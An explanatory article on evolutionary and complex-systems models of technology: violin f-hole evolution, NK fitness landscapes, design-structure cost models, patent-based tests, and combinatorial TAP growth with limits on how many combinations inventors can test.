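# Technology as an evolving complex system: what the models say about AI development and risk

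## What does it mean to treat technology as an evolving complex system?

Theories of technological evolution use ideas from biology to explain how tools, machines and methods change. In these theories, people make new versions of a technology by copying and altering old ones. They copy some versions more than others, so the mix of designs changes. Economists, biologists, physicists and historians have worked on this idea since the 1860s, and many now combine it with the study of complex systems, in which many parts affect one another. Most of the models were first developed for simpler things than artificial intelligence (AI), but some researchers have applied the combined models to AI to study how fast it will improve and how much control anyone has over its direction.

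### Variation, heredity and selection in a violin

According to *Light Will be Thrown* (2016), an overview of research on cultural evolution, any system can evolve in Darwin's sense if it has variation (its members differ), heredity (traits pass from one version or generation to the next) and selection (some variants survive or spread more than others because of their traits). None of these conditions requires genes. A variant's fitness is how much people copy it, fund it or keep it in use relative to its rivals. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* gives the example of Polynesian voyagers. Crews with better boats would plausibly have survived long crossings more often and passed the design on, so boats could improve even if nobody compared them.

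With violins, makers and buyers did the choosing. Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin*, followed the sound holes of the violin and its ancestors from the tenth century to the eighteenth. Medieval fiddles had round holes. Later makers cut half-moons, then c-shapes, and by the sixteenth century the f-shaped holes of the modern violin. The change mattered acoustically, because air moves through a sound hole mostly along its edge. Nia and colleagues proved that

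C = αL

where C is the conductance of the hole (how easily air flows through it), L is the length of its perimeter and α is a number that depends on its shape. For the same area of removed wood, the perimeter tripled between the round hole and the f-hole. Conductance rose only by half, since α fell as the shapes grew more slender, but that was enough to roughly double the power that the instrument radiates at its lowest resonance.

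The team then compared 470 violins from the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri workshops in Cremona, Italy. Between about 1560 and 1745, the f-holes lengthened by roughly 30% and estimated power rose by about 60%. Variation came at least partly from carving errors. According to MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin*, a maker who tried to reproduce the last hole exactly would miss by about 2%. Heredity was the copying, from one instrument to the next and from master to apprentice, and selection was the choice of which violin to copy. Nicholas Makris, one of the researchers, points out that makers needed only to hear which instrument was better, without knowing that the hole was the reason.

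To check whether slips of the knife could suffice, Nia and colleagues worked out how fast a trait can change when copying errors are the only source of novelty:

E = (⟨max_N⟩ − ⟨x⟩) / T

Here x is the trait, such as hole length, and ⟨x⟩ is its average. ⟨max_N⟩ is the average of the largest value in a pool of N instruments, and T is the time between generations, which the team put at a tenth of a year. The formula describes a maker who always copies the longest hole in the pool. If the pool holds just two violins and we read the 2% error as a standard deviation, holes would lengthen by about 11% a year. Real holes lengthened by about 0.15% a year. Every rate the team measured for the period before the nineteenth century was at most a tenth of the two-violin limit.

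So accident plus choice was fast enough, but this doesn't show that accident was the source. A maker who deliberately added a sliver each year would pass the same test, and Nia and colleagues allow for planned changes of that size. Stewart Pollens, replying in the magazine The Strad, thinks the accidental reading is plainly wrong. Stradivari placed and shaped his holes with drafting instruments and templates, and the long, open holes on Guarneri del Gesù's late violins were intentional. Pollens also doubts that loudness was makers' main aim before there were large concert halls.

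Pollens's point about Guarneri's late work is hard to answer. His point about loudness is more interesting for theory, because it accepts that selection occurred and disputes only which trait makers selected. Early in the nineteenth century, two scientists, Savart and Chanot, designed violins with holes very different from f-holes, and the instruments failed. Nia and colleagues calculate that the new holes gave 23% and 17% less power than f-holes, while Pollens blames their looks. Either trait would explain the failure, and we can't tell which it was from the surviving violins alone. Traits that hardly affect sound can also be passed down. Chitwood found in *Imitation, Genetic Lineages, and Time Influenced the Morphological Evolution of the Violin* that makers copied a few archetypal body outlines from one another, although the differences between them have little acoustic effect.

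### Complex systems and fitness landscapes

As the sound holes of Cremonese violins grew longer over two centuries, the bodies grew larger. A longer hole raises the pitch of the air resonance and a larger body lowers it, so the resonance stayed within about a semitone of customary pitch. A violin is in this sense a small system of interacting parts, and it is part of a larger system of teachers, buyers and concert halls.

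A complex system has many interacting parts that together produce emergent behaviour, which nobody could infer from studying each part alone. Emergent behaviour often depends on feedback, in which the output of a process returns as an input. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026) applies the idea to software engineering research, where findings influence funding priorities, and notes that such feedback loops let small changes have large effects. The vocabulary predates the computer models, and *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces it to cybernetics and general system theory in the mid-twentieth century.

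A thought experiment by the economist W. Brian Arthur shows feedback and emergence together. In *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009), he imagines cars arriving on an island with no traffic laws, where each driver picks a side of the road. Once slightly more drivers keep left, keeping left becomes safer, so more drivers do it, and a convention forms. No driver chose this convention, and studying a single car would not reveal it.

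Interaction between parts also shapes the fitness landscape, the most common picture in the field, which maps every possible design to its fitness. In a landscape for violins, one horizontal direction could stand for hole length, another for body volume, and the height of the ground for how much makers copy that combination. Copying errors produce violins slightly different from the old ones, selection keeps those on higher ground, and the population climbs. If the same hole length were best for every body volume, the climb would be simple. When the best length depends on the volume, the ground can have several peaks with valleys between them, and a population that moves only by small upward steps stops on whichever peak it reaches first. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* makes the same point about customs, that a population at a local peak can keep a trait that is worse than others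 available elsewhere. Savart and Chanot made large changes to the violin and, if the acoustic calculation is right, ended up with designs of lower fitness.

The picture is limited because a real technology varies in far more than two dimensions, and how well a design works changes as conditions change. When concert halls grew, louder instruments gained an advantage. Pollens notes that violin workers met the demand for volume by refitting old instruments with new bass-bars, bridges and strings, while leaving the f-holes alone.

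### From Butler's letter to Arthur's combinations

Samuel Butler, later famous as a novelist, got hold of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he emigrated to New Zealand. In June 1863, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, he published a letter under the name Cellarius in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treats the lever as the ancestor of all machinery and the pocket watch as a smaller descendant of thirteenth-century clocks. It gives usefulness to man the same role in the evolution of machines that natural selection has in the evolution of animals. Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over people, but granted that they still depended on people to reproduce.

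More than a century later, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave economists a working version of the idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Textbook economics modelled the firm as a single rational actor that maximises profit. Milton Friedman had defended this model by arguing that, whatever firms actually do, competition will leave the ones that behave as if they maximised profit. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that he examined this argument in his dissertation, using simple models of an evolving industry, and found that its conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. In the 1982 book, firms follow routines, settled ways of doing things that play roughly the role of genes. Profitable firms expand, while unprofitable ones shrink or search for better methods.

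Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, criticised the two standard explanations of technical progress, pull from market demand and push from science, for leaving out how technical and economic factors interact. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, restate the alternative. A technological paradigm is a body of knowledge together with shared habits of problem-solving and a basic model of the artefact. A trajectory is the path of improvement that the paradigm opens up. For aircraft, the improvements might be in speed, range and take-off weight. Firms build on past experience and learn techniques close to those they already use. A firm may therefore know that a rival has a better technique but not know how to adopt it. Improvements also create new problems. A faster machine tool, for example, needs different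 cutting materials, which force changes elsewhere in the machine.

Arthur thought that accounts of gradual variation and selection left out the origin of new kinds of technology. He argues in *Where Darwin doesn't fit* that the jet engine did not arise from accumulated changes to the piston engine. New kinds come from combining existing technologies, sometimes to harness a newly discovered phenomenon. The laser printer, for example, combined a computer, a laser and xerography, the process photocopiers use. What people can make next (the "adjacent possible") therefore depends on what they already have.

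Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested the idea in a simulation. Their program wired copies of one simple logic circuit together at random, kept any result that met a need on a preset list, and added it to the stock of components. After about 250,000 steps, the stock included an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When they removed the simpler needs from the list, the complex circuits never appeared. The experiment shows that random combination can build complicated things from simple ones if intermediate products are worth keeping. It doesn't show where needs come from, since the experimenters wrote the list.

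### Where technology differs from living things

*Transition Processes in Technological Systems* describes biological variation as random, with selection then acting on the resulting traits. Engineers, however, have goals, and *Light Will be Thrown* reports the objection that this makes the comparison between technology and biological evolution misleading. The strength of the objection seems to depend on how far ahead people can see. In *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, Wasserman (2025) recalls Darwin's remark that the first person to pick a pigeon with a slightly larger tail never dreamed of the fantail breed that would follow, and applies the same idea to violin makers. People can choose carefully at every step without knowing where the steps will lead. That is a reasonable account of many slow improvements but a poor account of satellite navigation, because putting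 atomic clocks into orbit takes deliberate planning.

Technologies can also merge across distant lineages. Animal species that diverged long ago cannot interbreed, but an engineer can combine a laser with a photocopier. *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages* (2015) concludes that networks represent technological descent better than family trees do, and cites patents, where an invention often descends from many earlier ones. The difference from biology is one of degree. Arthur grants that some bacteria share genes and that complex cells occasionally emerged from combinations of simpler structures.

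Then there is learning. If someone cuts off a rat's tail, its young still have tails, whereas a maker who improves a finished violin can copy the improvement into the next one. That is one reason technology can change within decades or less, a contrast with biology that *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023) draws. *The Fate of Evolutionary Archaeology* (2013), which supplies the rat, goes further and holds that the mathematics of natural selection applies only where the inheritance of acquired traits is absent or negligible. This looks too strong. The geneticist George Price's equation, in its full form, has room for both:

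Δx̄ = Cov(w, x)/w̄ + E(w·Δx)/w̄

Here x̄ is the average of a trait, w is fitness, w̄ is average fitness, and Δx is the difference in the trait between a parent and its copies. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures any change during transmission, including learned improvements. The equation holds however large either term is. But the objection does show that a model with only selection will be misleading when transmission accounts for most of the change.

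Nelson (2005), in *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism*, distinguishes a strict programme, which looks for close cultural counterparts to biological variables and mechanisms, from a more flexible one. Foresight, merging and learning all count against the strict version. The flexible version can accommodate them, but its users must specify for each technology what varies and how it is passed on.

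### Four meanings of "dimension" and three kinds of claim

A dimension is one quantity or factor that can vary in a model, but authors who write about the interacting dimensions of technology have quite different factors in mind:

- The parts of a design, such as a violin's holes, plates and air cavity. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) represents Arthur's view this way, as a graph whose links show which components depend on which.
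- The inputs to research, such as skilled labour and equipment, or in AI computing power and data.
- The traits under selection. For a violin these might be loudness, looks and price.
- The social institutions around a technology, including workshops, pitch standards and concert halls. *Innovation for sustainability* belongs here, with its account of technology and society evolving together.

A result about one of these need not apply to another. For example, adding interacting parts may make a design harder to improve, while adding an input to research may make improvement easier.

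Claims in the field also differ in kind. C = αL is part of a mathematical model. It follows from stated assumptions (a thin plate, and a hole much smaller than the wavelength of the sound) and is only as reliable as those assumptions. The 30% lengthening of f-holes is a statistical regularity, a pattern in data that may disappear when the conditions or the sample change. Pollens expects this one to disappear if the sample includes other makers and later instruments. Butler's comparison of clocks with extinct reptiles is an analogy, which carries an idea from one domain to another because the two look alike. An analogy can suggest what to look for, but it isn't evidence that the thing is there. Butler used the resemblance to demand that people destroy every machine at once, though he admitted that he could hardly conceive how machines would reproduce without human help.

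## How do links between the parts of a technology set its rate of improvement?

A change that improves one part of a design can make other parts work worse. Violins with longer sound holes, for example, needed larger bodies to keep the air resonance near its customary pitch. In the NK model, a mathematical model from biology, such links between parts can stop improvement altogether because they create local peaks on the fitness landscape. In a later mathematical model of production costs, links never stop improvement but slow it by an amount we can calculate from a diagram of which parts affect which.

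### Local peaks in a three-part design

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed the NK model in the late 1980s. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) traces it to an earlier model in which every design had a random fitness, unrelated to that of its neighbours. Biologists call this a house of cards because any single change destroys whatever evolution has built. In reality, a small change usually leaves most of a design working as before, so Kauffman looked for a model that let him adjust the ruggedness of the landscape.

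A design in the NK model has N parts. Each part takes one of two forms, written 0 or 1, and makes a contribution to fitness that depends on its own form and on the forms of K other parts. The fitness F of the whole design is the average contribution:

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

The modeller draws each part's contribution at random, usually between 0 and 1, with a separate draw for each combination of forms that affects the part. The search changes one part at a time and keeps the change if F rises.

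Frenken, Marengo and Valente, in *Interdependencies, nearly-decomposability and adaptation*, give two examples with three parts:

| Design | Fitness with K = 0 | Fitness with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 011 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

With K = 0, the best form of each part does not depend on the others, so there is a single peak, 110, and every climb ends there. With K = 2, each part depends on both of the others. The best design is 100, but 010 is also a peak, because changing any one of its parts gives a worse design (110, 000 or 011). A search that reaches 010 therefore stops there.

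A search can easily end on the wrong peak. A climb can finish at 010 from seven of the eight designs (counting 010 itself), but at the best design, 100, from only five. Frenken and colleagues count four for 100, but they omit the climb from 111 through 110. A search that starts at a random design and chooses at random among the available improvements reaches 100 only 31% of the time.

A search that could change two parts at once would not get stuck at 010, because it could move directly to 100. Frenken and colleagues point out that the number of peaks therefore depends on how people search as well as on the design. A search that can change every part at once never gets stuck, but it may have to test all 2^N designs.

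When every part depends on every other (K = N − 1), the fitness values of all designs are independent. Each design has N neighbours, so the chance that it is fitter than all of them is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N designs, so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1), which *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) lists among the model's basic properties. This gives two peaks for three parts, as in the example, and about 50,000 for twenty.

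Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, proved that large designs have a similar problem whenever K grows in proportion to N. There are then exponentially many nearly-best designs that have no more in common than designs picked at random. Close to the maximum, no path of small steps connects them without losing fitness. At a given lower level of fitness, such a path very probably does exist if K is a small enough fraction of N.

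A design is much easier to improve when its parts form separate groups. Suppose twelve parts form four blocks of three, with links only inside each block. Each block has two peaks on average, so the whole design has 2⁴ = 16, compared with about 315 if all twelve parts affect one another. Engineers who know where the blocks are can also work on each one separately, testing 4 × 8 = 32 combinations instead of 4,096. Hwang and colleagues show that, for a given K, the number of peaks depends on whether parts interact with their neighbours or with randomly chosen partners, although Kauffman thought the arrangement of links hardly mattered.

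A few links can be better than none. In Kauffman's simulations, the local peaks were highest on average when K was small but positive. A plausible explanation is that no combination of parts can be especially good without links, while too many links make the search stop at a mediocre one.

### A test on patents

Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson looked for this trade-off among real inventions in *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001). They treated each US patent as a combination of components, represented by the technical subclasses listed on the patent. They couldn't observe the physical links between components, so they inferred them from earlier patents. A subclass counted as easy to combine if inventors had already combined it with many others, relative to the number of patents in it. A patent whose subclasses were hard to combine counted as highly interdependent. They measured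 an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it.

Intermediate interdependence gave the best results, roughly as we would expect from Kauffman's simulations. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing (2016) build on this finding in *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants* to study how technologies acquire new uses. But the evidence is indirect. Inventors may seldom combine two subclasses because nobody has a use for the combination, even if it would be easy to make. And citations measure how much later inventors drew on a patent, not how fast a technology improved.

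MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* presents the trade-off to managers as a choice between modular designs, which are predictable but tend to yield small improvements, and tightly coupled ones, which are riskier but more likely to yield breakthroughs. Its best example is the inkjet printer. Lord Kelvin published the basic concept in 1867, and IBM, Xerox and others later spent millions of dollars on printers that never worked reliably. The chemistry of the ink, the layout of the heating resistors and the shape of the electrical pulse all affected one another. Blind search failed on this rugged landscape, as it does in the NK model. Hewlett-Packard succeeded after its researchers studied the physics of superheated liquids, which showed them where in the large space of combinations to look.

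### From random attempts to a power law

In the NK model, a search that changes one part at a time eventually stops. Most technologies that people still work on keep getting better, though more slowly in some cases than in others, so a theory of improvement rates needs a different set-up. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built one by simplifying an earlier model of production that Kauffman had helped to develop. Their design has n parts, which can also be steps in a manufacturing process. Each part has a cost, and the cost of the whole is the sum:

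c = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n

A part might be the step "move a box across a room", which a factory could do with a forklift or a conveyor belt. Switching to the belt changes the cost of that step, and probably of the loading and packing steps next to it. Engineers record such links in a design structure matrix, a square grid with one row and one column for each part. A mark in row i and column j means a change to part j affects part i. The diagonal is always full, because changing a part affects its own cost. McNerney and colleagues show the matrix of a car's brake system, which has 13 parts.

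Reading down column j gives the set of parts that change when part j changes. This set is the cluster of part j, and its size is the part's connectivity. Improvement then takes place by trial and error:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find its cluster in the matrix.
3. Draw a new random cost for every part in the cluster.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep all of them. Otherwise, keep all the old ones.

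The supply of new versions never runs out, so the search can't get permanently stuck. It does become slower, and the simplest case shows why. Take a single part whose new cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If its current cost is c, the chance that a new draw is lower is also c. A successful draw lands on average halfway between c and zero, which saves c/2. Multiplying the chance by the saving gives the expected change per attempt:

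dc/dt ≈ −(c/2) × c = −c²/2

where t is the number of attempts. The solution falls as 1/t, a result that the economist John Muth had reached in 1986 by another route. A typical success halves the cost, but it also makes the next success half as likely.

Now suppose that the part belongs to a cluster of d parts, whose new costs together have to beat the old total. For two parts, we can picture the draw as a random point in a square with sides of length 1. The successful draws form a triangle in one corner, with area c²/2, where c is now the cluster's current cost. For d parts the chance is

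c^d / d!

as long as c is no more than 1. The effect is severe once costs are low. At c = 0.1, an attempt on a single part succeeds one time in 10. For a cluster of two it succeeds one time in 200, and for a cluster of four about one time in 240,000.

The average saving from a success is still proportional to c. If every cluster has d parts, the expected change in total cost is therefore proportional to c × c^d, or c^(d+1). McNerney and colleagues also allow cheap versions to be rarer than they are under an even spread of costs. They assume that the chance of drawing a cost below some low value c is proportional to c^γ. If γ = 1, halving the target makes a success half as likely, and if γ = 2, it makes a success a quarter as likely. With this adjustment, the equation becomes

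dc/dt ≈ −K c^(γd+1)

Here K is just a constant and has nothing to do with Kauffman's K. The solution is

c(t) = c(0) × (1 + t/t₀)^(−1/(γd))

where t₀ is another constant, which sets the length of a slow initial phase. After that phase, cost falls as a power of the number of attempts, with exponent 1/(γd). If γd = 3, each doubling of attempts leaves the cost at 79% of its previous level, close to the 80% that studies of experience curves often report for each doubling of cumulative production.

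A machine with a thousand parts eventually improves along the same power law as a machine with ten, if the connectivity and γ are the same, because the number of parts does not appear in the exponent. The larger machine has a longer initial phase because the search comes back to each part less often.

### When one part holds back the rest

Connectivity varies in real designs. A part can then improve in two ways: through its own cluster, or through the cluster of another part that affects it. As costs fall, attempts on large clusters become hopeless much faster than attempts on small ones, so the smallest cluster that contains a part ends up setting that part's pace. The slowest part, in turn, ends up setting the pace of the whole design. McNerney and colleagues define design complexity accordingly:

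d* = maxᵢ (dᵢ^min)

where dᵢ^min is the size of the smallest cluster through which part i can improve. The exponent of the power law becomes 1/(γd*). Here are two designs with four parts each:

| Part changed | Parts affected in the first design | Parts affected in the second design |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | A, B |
| B | A, B | A, B |
| C | A, C | C, D |
| D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

In the first design, A, B and C can all improve through clusters of two. D appears only in its own cluster, which has four parts, so d* = 4. With γ = 1, cost eventually falls as t^(−1/4), and each doubling of attempts cuts it by about 16%. In the second design, changing C affects D instead of A. This gives D a cluster of two as well, so d* = 2, and each doubling cuts cost by about 29%. Halving cost takes 16 times as many attempts in the first design but only 4 times as many in the second.

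Both matrices contain ten marks, so they have the same average connectivity. Adding a link can even speed up improvement. If changing C in the first design affected D as well as A, then D could improve through a cluster of three, and the cut per doubling would rise from 16% to 21%. McNerney and colleagues suggest that engineers may be able to speed up a technology's improvement by reducing the links between its parts. In their model, though, removing links raises the long-run rate only if it gives the slowest part a smaller cluster to improve through.

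A bottleneck also makes the total cost fall in sudden drops separated by longer and longer standstills. In the first design, A, B and C soon become cheap, and D accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. An attempt on D succeeds with a probability of about c⁴/24, so the total hardly changes for a long time. When an attempt does succeed, the new costs are spread over all four parts, and D's own cost drops on average to a fifth of the old total. The other three parts become more expensive for a while, but they soon become cheap again because their clusters are small. If D's cost has fallen to a fifth, its next success is 5⁴ = 625 times less likely per attempt.

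McNerney and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations for each of three seven-part designs. In one design, four parts were equally slow. Their separate jumps averaged out, and the cost of the whole fell fairly steadily. In another, the slowest part needed a cluster of four and the next slowest a cluster of two. Cost then came down like a staircase, and some runs were far ahead of others although the matrix was identical. A long standstill in such a design is therefore poor evidence that the technology has reached its limit, and a recent jump is equally poor evidence that progress has sped up for good. (Shortages of research inputs such as computing power can also hold up progress, but they are not parts of the design and need a different model.)

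### Evidence from 27 technologies

Historical records usually give performance by year, because nobody counts attempts. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, test an extension of the model that deals with this:

K_J = A_J × K / d_J

K_J is technology J's yearly improvement rate, and d_J is its average connectivity. A_J depends on how performance scales with the design variables. K, which is the same for all technologies, is the growth rate of the stock of usable ideas from all of science and engineering. The formula fits the earlier result if the number of attempts grows along with the stock of ideas. If attempts rise by a constant percentage each year, and cost falls as attempts to the power −1/d, then cost falls each year by a percentage that is roughly constant and proportional to 1/d.

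There are physical reasons to expect d to differ between technologies. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of computer chips with machines that handle large amounts of power. A chip processes information at very low power, so its designers can accept the power wasted by deliberately mismatching the electrical properties of neighbouring components, which keeps the components from disturbing one another. Designers of high-power machinery have to match the components to avoid losses, which makes the components depend on one another. They also spend much of their time on side effects such as heat.

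A technology's d can be computed from its design structure matrix, but Basnet and Magee found only one published matrix for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew. To compare d with rates of improvement, they estimated it from the text of patents instead. They took the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 technologies, whose performance had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. After reading 60 patents closely, they chose six word stems that usually signalled a conflict between parts or an unwanted side effect: "prevent", "undesir-", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantag-" and "overcom-". They took more occurrences per 100,000 words as a sign of higher connectivity. Aircraft and electric power transmission had the highest counts, while CT scanners and superconductors had the lowest.

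Improvement rates correlated with the inverse of the word count at r = 0.56 (p = 0.002). The correlation is positive, as the formula requires, and accounts for a little under a third of the variation. Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation on 20 random groups of 14 technologies and always found a positive correlation, between 0.41 and 0.81. Since the groups overlap heavily, this mainly checks that one or two unusual technologies don't produce the result.

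The word counts may reflect things other than interactions between parts. Aircraft patents, for example, may mention failure often because failures in the air kill people. Slow progress could also cause a high count, if inventors in difficult fields write more about the difficulties. And a word count measures average connectivity at best, whereas in the four-part example two designs with the same average improved at very different rates. The study supports the general idea that interactions slow improvement, but it doesn't test the formula for d*.

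The proper test that McNerney and colleagues describe would be difficult even with plenty of matrices. The exponent depends on γ as well as d*, and nobody knows how to measure γ independently. The value of d* also depends on how finely engineers divide the design. A matrix that treats a car's electrical system as one part will give a different value from one that lists every component.

Studies of real designs have gone further with relatives of the NK model, but they address variety rather than speed. *The early development of the steam engine* (Frenken and Nuvolari, 2003) analysed the British steam engines of 1760 to 1800, describing each design by features such as its steam pressure and whether it had a separate condenser. Designs became more varied over the period and split into distinct types for different users. James Watt's engine used less fuel than Thomas Newcomen's older one, but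 Newcomen's cost less to buy and kept its advantage where coal was cheap. We would expect this if the landscape has several peaks, although here the peaks arise partly because users wanted different things.

### Random draws, fixed links and added-up costs

Engineers don't choose designs at random. Frenken (2001), in *Fitness landscapes, heuristics and technological paradigms*, criticises evolutionary economists for relying on random search, and Kauffman came to a related view. In *Optimal Search on a Technology Landscape*, he, Lobo and Macready object that models of random sampling ignore how a firm's present technology guides its next step. This matters a great deal for the McNerney model, whose derivation is sound but assumes that people learn nothing from the design they already have. If each attempt instead starts from the existing design and changes its cost by some random percentage,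 the chance of success no longer shrinks as the cost falls, and cost declines exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than any power law. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a search of this kind could change their predictions.

The matrix is also fixed, but some of the most important inventions change which parts affect which. In Newcomen's engine, steam condensed inside the working cylinder, so every stroke cooled the cylinder and the next one had to reheat it. Watt moved the condensation into a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. We can read this as a change to the matrix that removed a conflict no adjustment to the old engine would have resolved. If such a change alters d*, the exponent should change too, and McNerney and colleagues propose looking for this in the history of individual technologies.

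The last assumption is that costs simply add up. That is reasonable for a bill of materials but not for reliability, where one bad part can ruin the whole. It also leaves out why engineers accept links, which is that closely matched parts can perform better together. In the 1980s, Sun Microsystems built workstations around standard microprocessors. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Sun's workstations had less computing power for years than those of Apollo Computer, whose customised components were more tightly coupled. Apollo then struggled to keep up its pace of innovation, and Sun overtook it. The McNerney model cannot represent Apollo's early lead, because links in the model affect how fast a design improves but never make it better to begin with.

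## Does combining old inventions into new ones make growth explosive?

In the models of design complexity, engineers improve a product whose list of parts stays the same, and each success makes the next one harder to find. But inventions also become parts of other inventions. The more kinds of things people have, the more combinations they can try, and in the simplest mathematical models of this, growth accelerates until the number of inventions heads for infinity. Whether real technology can grow this way depends on whether inventors run short of combinations or of the time, people and money to test them. Patent records suggest that the resources for testing are scarcer.

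### The adjacent possible and the TAP equation

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the powered aeroplane, which was several inventions away until people had both gliders and internal combustion engines. Combining the two then took only one step. Stuart Kauffman, one of the paper's co-authors, calls everything within one step the "adjacent possible". Each invention enlarges it, because the invention can go into combinations that nobody could try before.

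Kauffman's Theory of the Adjacent Possible (TAP) turns this into an equation for the number of kinds of items. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i)

Here Mₜ is the number of items at step t, and μ is the fraction that disappears at each step through obsolescence or extinction. C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of Mₜ, and αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that yield a new item. The sum runs from i = 2 (pairs) to i = Mₜ (all items together).

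If nothing disappears and every combination works, two items allow one pair, making three items after one step. Three items allow three pairs and one triple, for a total of seven. Seven items allow 120 combinations, for a total of 127, and one step later the total is about 10³⁸. In general, M items can form 2^M − M − 1 combinations of two or more, so the total at each step becomes an exponent in the next. Some of this growth is double counting, because the original pair is added again at each step. Cortês and colleagues remove the repeats and get 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10¹⁷, which is almost as explosive.

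In reality, few combinations work. If 1% of combinations succeed at each step, a stock that starts at two items passes ten billion at step 85. It grows slowly for nearly all of that time. The average count takes more than fifty steps to rise from two to three, and at step 80 it is still below eight.

The sudden turn happens because one extra item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, since it can replace an existing item in any of them. If the first new item takes T steps, the second takes at most T/2, the third at most T/4, and so on. These times add up to no more than 2T, so a continuous-time version of the model reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called the blow-up. A lower success rate only postpones it. If one combination in 10,000 succeeds, the plateau lasts about 7,800 steps. Making large combinations harder than small ones doesn't help much either. If 1% of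 pairs succeed, 0.01% of triples, and so on down, the blow-up comes at step 144 instead of step 85.

Losses can prevent the blow-up, but only if they exceed the gains from the start. With two items and a 1% success rate, the expected gain is 0.01 items per step, and losing 0.5% of two items exactly cancels it. So the critical extinction rate is 0.005. If all combinations have the same success rate α and there are M₀ items at the start, the formula is

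μ_critical = α(2^M₀ − M₀ − 1) / M₀

Above this critical loss rate, every loss leaves fewer combinations to try, so the gains shrink until no items are left. Below it, the number of items always blows up eventually, and even a rate of 0.004999 delays this only to step 686. With ten items instead of two, the critical rate is slightly above 100%, so no rate of loss can stop the growth. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) studies a version with random events, where either blow-up or extinction can happen by chance when gains and losses are nearly equal.

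### Exponential growth with almost no warning

Many inventions improve a single existing thing and combine nothing. Cortês and colleagues mention a new spinning top that fixes a fault in the previous model. They add a term for such changes:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ(1 − μ) + α₁Mₜ + α Σ C(Mₜ, i)

This is called the two-scale model because modification works much faster than combination. In one example, the modification parameter α₁ is 0.01 and the combination parameter α is one in a million. Modification makes the total grow by 1% per step, which is ordinary exponential growth. Combinations hardly matter until there are about 17 items, around step 210, and then the total grows explosively.

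Growth barely changes before the blow-up. If we start the example with two items, growth at step 160 is about 1.01% per step instead of 1.00%, and at step 190 it is still below 1.1%. Small random fluctuations in real data would easily hide such differences. Cortês and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict the timing of a blow-up until it is under way. They suggest that the equation might describe humanity's growing impact on the environment, and that if so, our species could be at risk within decades.

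The argument depends mostly on that "if". The two-scale model shows that a long record of steady growth can't rule out a blow-up, but the same record fits plain exponential growth equally well, so it can't support a prediction of blow-up either. In this example, counting combinations separately from modifications gives an early warning that the total hides. Combinations supply about 1% of new items at step 160 and about 7% by step 190, and their contribution doubles with every item added.

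The example is also hard to apply to an economy. A thousand items can form about 10³⁰¹ combinations, so if all of them counted, the success rate would have to be extremely small to delay the blow-up at all. Researchers who apply the equation to economic history therefore usually count only combinations of up to four items. This makes growth less extreme, but it still blows up, as it would even if only pairs counted.

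### When inventors can't test everything

In the TAP equation, doubling the number of possible combinations doubles the number of successes. This assumes that people try all of them, or at least a constant fraction. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, argued that the ultimate limit to growth is our ability to turn an abundance of potential ideas into usable ones. He compares research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plants to breed better varieties.

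Imagine a station with 1,000 varieties. There are 499,500 possible pairs, but the station has room to test only 500 crosses a season. If 2% of the crosses succeed, it gains ten varieties. Those ten add about 10,000 pairs to a queue from which the station has just removed 500. The queue grows longer every season, and progress doesn't speed up at all. A simple way to write this is

dM/dt = s × min(U, R)

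where U is the number of untested combinations, R is the number that people can test per year, and s is the share that succeeds. Once U is larger than R, only R matters. If R is constant, the number of inventions grows along a straight line. If R rises in proportion to M, perhaps because inventions make society richer and it hires more researchers, growth is exponential. The blow-up returns only if R rises more than in proportion to M.

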